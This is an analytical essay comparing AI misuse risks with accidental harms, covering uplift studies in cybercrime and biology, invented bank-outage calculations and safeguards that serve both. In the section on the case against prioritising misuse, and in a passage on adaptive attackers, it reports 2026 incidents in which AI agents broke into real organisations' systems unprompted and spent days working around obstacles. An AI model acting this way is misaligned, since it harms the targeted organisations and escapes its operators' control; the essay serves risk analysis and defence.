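As an invented example, suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 4 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The total harm is $2 million a year. If AI attracts 10 more groups, lets each group make 5 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the harm rises to $4.8 million. Murray and colleagues call the increase in the success rate *efficacy uplift* (here 1.6 times) and the increase in the number of attacks *volume uplift* (here 1.5 times). The distinction is useful to defenders, who might respond to efficacy uplift with better security and to volume uplift with more staff.

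To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They then used a version of the Delphi technique to ask nine cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to complete each step using an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected harm. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which makes this result less striking. Human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

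Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, with a gap that could exceed a factor of ten. The apparent reductions in risk from AI in two scenarios are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

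The models also assume that defences stay the same. But a bank that loses money to attackers will probably spend more on security, and an attack that earns a lot of money will attract imitators. This is less of a problem for the accident formula, since profit does not make faulty software changes more common.

SaferAI says it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. In a brief explanation, it agrees that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety, whose methods it is adapting, but thinks analysts can still construct plausible pathways for cyberattacks. This seems reasonable because analysts of cyberattacks have a catalogue of real methods and some crime statistics, while nobody has comparable records for AI systems that escape human control.

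### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence of what AI adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

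The main test was whether participants could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that this does not show AI was useless. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher rate.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a small negative effect is also possible. They caution against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

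A computer-based experiment gave a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores for comparison. But answering questions about cell culture doesn't show that someone can keep cells alive, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

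An analyst who used an uplift of 4.16 instead of 1.4 at one step of a biological attack would estimate about three times the risk. Even a careful experiment therefore leaves a lot to judgement. Neither experiment measured how many people want to make a biological weapon, or how much harm they would do if they succeeded.

### How the two kinds of analysis differ

| | Misuse | Harm without an attacker |
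|---|---|---|
| Origin | A person who wants to cause harm | An error, a failed safeguard, interacting systems or widespread reliance |
| Baseline | What the attacker could do with other tools | What would go wrong if people or older software did the work |
| Evidence | Capability tests, uplift studies, crime records and intelligence | Error rates, near misses, outages and tests of several safeguards together |
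| How risk grows with use | With the number of attackers who get access and how much it helps them | With the number of uses and the number of organisations that share a model |
| Safeguards that help | Refusals, identity checks and controls on dangerous materials | Realistic tests, gradual updates and trained staff who can take over |
| Who can act | Developers, police, intelligence agencies and suppliers of dangerous materials | Developers, customers, industry regulators and emergency planners |

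The row on growth implies that developers need to track both total use and suspicious accounts. If a million honest engineers start using a model, the risk of misuse barely changes, but they create millions of new opportunities for error, which a developer tracking only suspicious accounts would miss. If ten skilled criminals get access instead, the number of accidents barely changes, but the risk of an attack may rise a lot without a noticeable change in total use.

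The baselines also require different information. For an attack, the analyst needs to know what criminals can do without the model, and criminals try to keep that secret. For an accident, the banks can look at their own records from before they used agents. Those records become less useful as the software changes and the engineers who did the work leave.

### A like-for-like comparison

Governments already compare dissimilar risks. According to Touzet and colleagues, the UK's National Risk Register plots threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart of likelihood and impact. The banks can make a simpler comparison by counting the additional outages AI causes at several banks each year. All the figures here are invented.

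Suppose criminals make ten serious attacks a year on the banks' shared systems. Without AI, 0.2% of these attacks would stop payments at several banks, and with AI, 0.5% would.

The earlier calculation gave an estimate of 0.04 large outages a year from accidents. It used a provisional baseline of 0.02 for engineers working without agents. Suppose the banks then check their records and find that 0.01 is more accurate.

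| | Outages a year without AI | Outages a year with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 × 0.2% = 0.02 | 10 × 0.5% = 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Accidents | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

AI adds the same number of outages in both rows. Attacks become 2.5 times as common and accidents 4 times as common, but the multiples differ only because accidents have a smaller baseline. Readers given only the multiples would not see that the increases are equal.

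The baseline for engineers can be lower even if they make as many mistakes as the agents, because engineers at different banks rarely make the same mistake on the same night. In the earlier estimate, the agents caused 0.4 outages a year, of which 1 in 10 hit several banks, or 0.04 a year. If engineers also caused 0.4 outages a year but only 1 in 40 hit several banks, they would cause 0.01 of these large outages a year. An experiment like the biology trial that compared one engineer with one agent would then find no difference, even though using the agents everywhere would make large outages four times as common.

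The tie is fragile. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Attacks added by AI | Accidents added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Only 1 in 20 of the agents' outages hits several banks | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| AI doubles the number of attacks | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Attacks double for reasons unrelated to AI | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| The agents make twice as many changes | 0.03 | 0.07 |

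If the banks halved the share of faults that hit several of them, perhaps by using two unrelated models, attacks would be three times as important as accidents. If attacks doubled from ten to twenty a year, the number of outages attributable to AI would depend on whether AI caused the increase. Twenty attacks with a 0.5% success rate give 0.10 outages a year. If AI caused the extra ten attacks, subtracting the original baseline of 0.02 leaves 0.08. If they would have happened anyway, the baseline is 20 × 0.2% = 0.04, which leaves 0.06.

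The last row assumes that nobody would have made the extra software changes without the agents, so the baseline stays at 0.01 and accidents come out ahead of misuse. This assumption is plausible, since people often do more of something when it becomes cheap.

Analysts rarely know any of these inputs to within a factor of two, so they should not put much weight on which of two risks ranks higher when the estimates are close. They would learn more by finding out which assumption, if changed, would reverse the ranking and then measuring it better.

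### The case for putting misuse first

An outage caused by an attack can do more harm than an accidental one because attackers look for the worst outcome. A criminal group can choose the busiest shopping day of the year and delete the banks' backups first. In the earlier estimate, one in five large accidental outages lasted a week, and the average cost was €480 million. If attackers could make half of their outages last a week, the average would be €1.05 billion. The same 0.03 extra outages a year would then add about €32 million in expected annual harm if caused by attacks, compared with about €14 million if caused by accidents.

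The difference could be much greater for biological weapons, because a terrorist can choose the pathogen and release it in a crowd. But intent matters less after the release, since a contagious virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident can still spread from person to person.

AI agents also make the distinction between adaptive attackers and non-adaptive faults less clear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days looking for ways around obstacles, although nobody had told them to attack the company. A safeguard designed for random errors would probably not stop agents like these.

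Another argument for putting misuse first is that developers can test dangerous capabilities before release and act on the results, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a country will come to depend too heavily on one model. However, the biology experiments show how uncertain it can be to infer real harm from a test score. Some important factors in accidents are also easy to test, such as the share of faulty changes that the banks' checks miss.

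Governments also have expertise in misuse that companies lack. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may not have access to the necessary specialists. Government agencies can study such risks in classified settings and prosecute people who misuse models. Governments also employ accident specialists, such as air crash investigators, nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors. But these specialists are spread across many agencies, and a developer whose model is used in fifty industries may not know whom to ask.

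Perhaps the best argument concerns who can prevent the harm. A bank can refuse to let an agent change its payment software, but the victims of a biological weapon cannot stop a stranger from asking a model for help, and the developer may be the only one who can. This argument is strong for weapons but weaker for shared dependence, because shops and patients have no say in which model the banks use and no single bank can see the whole risk.

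### The case against

The incidents of 2026 are the most obvious evidence against putting misuse first. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. A threat profile starts with a person who wants to do harm, but there was no such person in these cases. Many of the incidents happened during hacking tests, which companies run largely to find out how dangerous their models would be if misused, so work meant to prevent misuse led to accidents.

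Analysts who focus on misuse can reply that these incidents did limited damage and mostly involved models without their usual safeguards, while criminals do far more harm. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars, though most of that total has nothing to do with AI. The models also needed the same hacking skills that misuse analysts already measure, but measuring those skills would not have revealed to the companies that the test network was open or that agents were sharing a message board.

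Some harms also have no culprit. Police can arrest a hacker, and a developer can close a criminal's account, but neither can do much when many banks each make a sensible choice and the country ends up dependent on one model. Analysts who always start by looking for a culprit will tend to overlook such harms, however large.

AI developers could concentrate on what only they can do and leave these problems to institutions that already deal with them, such as labour ministries and central banks. That division of work makes sense only if those institutions have the information they need, and financial authorities still lack some of it.

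Published scenarios mostly describe attackers, even though AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample of past incidents. The first good study of how banks' safeguards fail together might therefore be more informative than another study of chatbots and pathogens.

Defenders of the current emphasis on misuse can answer that incident counts do not measure severity. One engineered pandemic could do more harm than every incident in the database combined. The neglect of accident risks is a good reason to spend more on researching them, since a little work may resolve a lot of uncertainty. It is a weaker reason to move money away from existing protections, because the research might find that the neglected risks are small.

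These arguments do not support the same order of priority for every kind of harm. Misuse probably deserves priority for biological weapons, where the worst outcome is enormous and the developer may be the only one able to refuse help. For payments, the order depends on figures that the banks could measure but mostly haven't. A company would do better to rank individual scenarios than to finish all its misuse scenarios before starting on the rest, and to reserve some of its research budget for the scenarios with the least evidence.

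### Safeguards that serve both, and safeguards that serve one

When the order is uncertain, a safeguard that works against both attacks and accidents is especially valuable.

| Safeguard | Against an attacker | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Giving agents few permissions | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Limits what a mistaken agent can do |
| Updating one bank at a time | Helps, unless the harmful change stays inactive until every bank has it | Confines a faulty change to one bank if engineers notice it in time |
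| Keeping staff who can run payments by hand | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage |
| Identity checks and refusals | Make it harder for criminals to get help | Do little, since the banks are honest customers |
| Screening orders for DNA | Makes dangerous material harder to get | Does little for a laboratory that may lawfully hold a virus |
| Testing with payments from older terminals | Does little | Reveals a fault that the usual tests miss |

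Several measures that NIST suggests against misuse would also reduce accidents. For example, a developer can release a model to a small group first, or return to a previous version when something goes wrong. During a limited release, the developer watches for suspicious requests to catch misuse, but it has to watch what happens to ordinary requests to catch accidents.

Some safeguards reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of unintended harm. For example, NIST suggests removing dangerous biological data from a model's training material. This may make the model less useful to a terrorist, but it could also worsen its advice to a vaccine researcher who asks how to contain a virus. Developers could reduce this conflict by keeping information about containment and removing information about making pathogens more dangerous, though the two may be hard to separate.

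Using several unrelated models makes a simultaneous accident less likely, but gives attackers more systems to search for weaknesses. This may help an attacker who needs to stop only one bank, though stopping all of them will probably be harder.

Publishing details about failures and safeguards can help prevent accidents, but it can also make misuse easier. If one bank publishes the reason for a faulty change, others can check their own software for the same mistake. A developer that publishes exactly how it detects requests about weapons may help people avoid detection. NIST recommends that developers share as much detail about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. Accident reports can usually include more detail, but a bank should still fix a weakness before describing it, because an attacker could exploit it.
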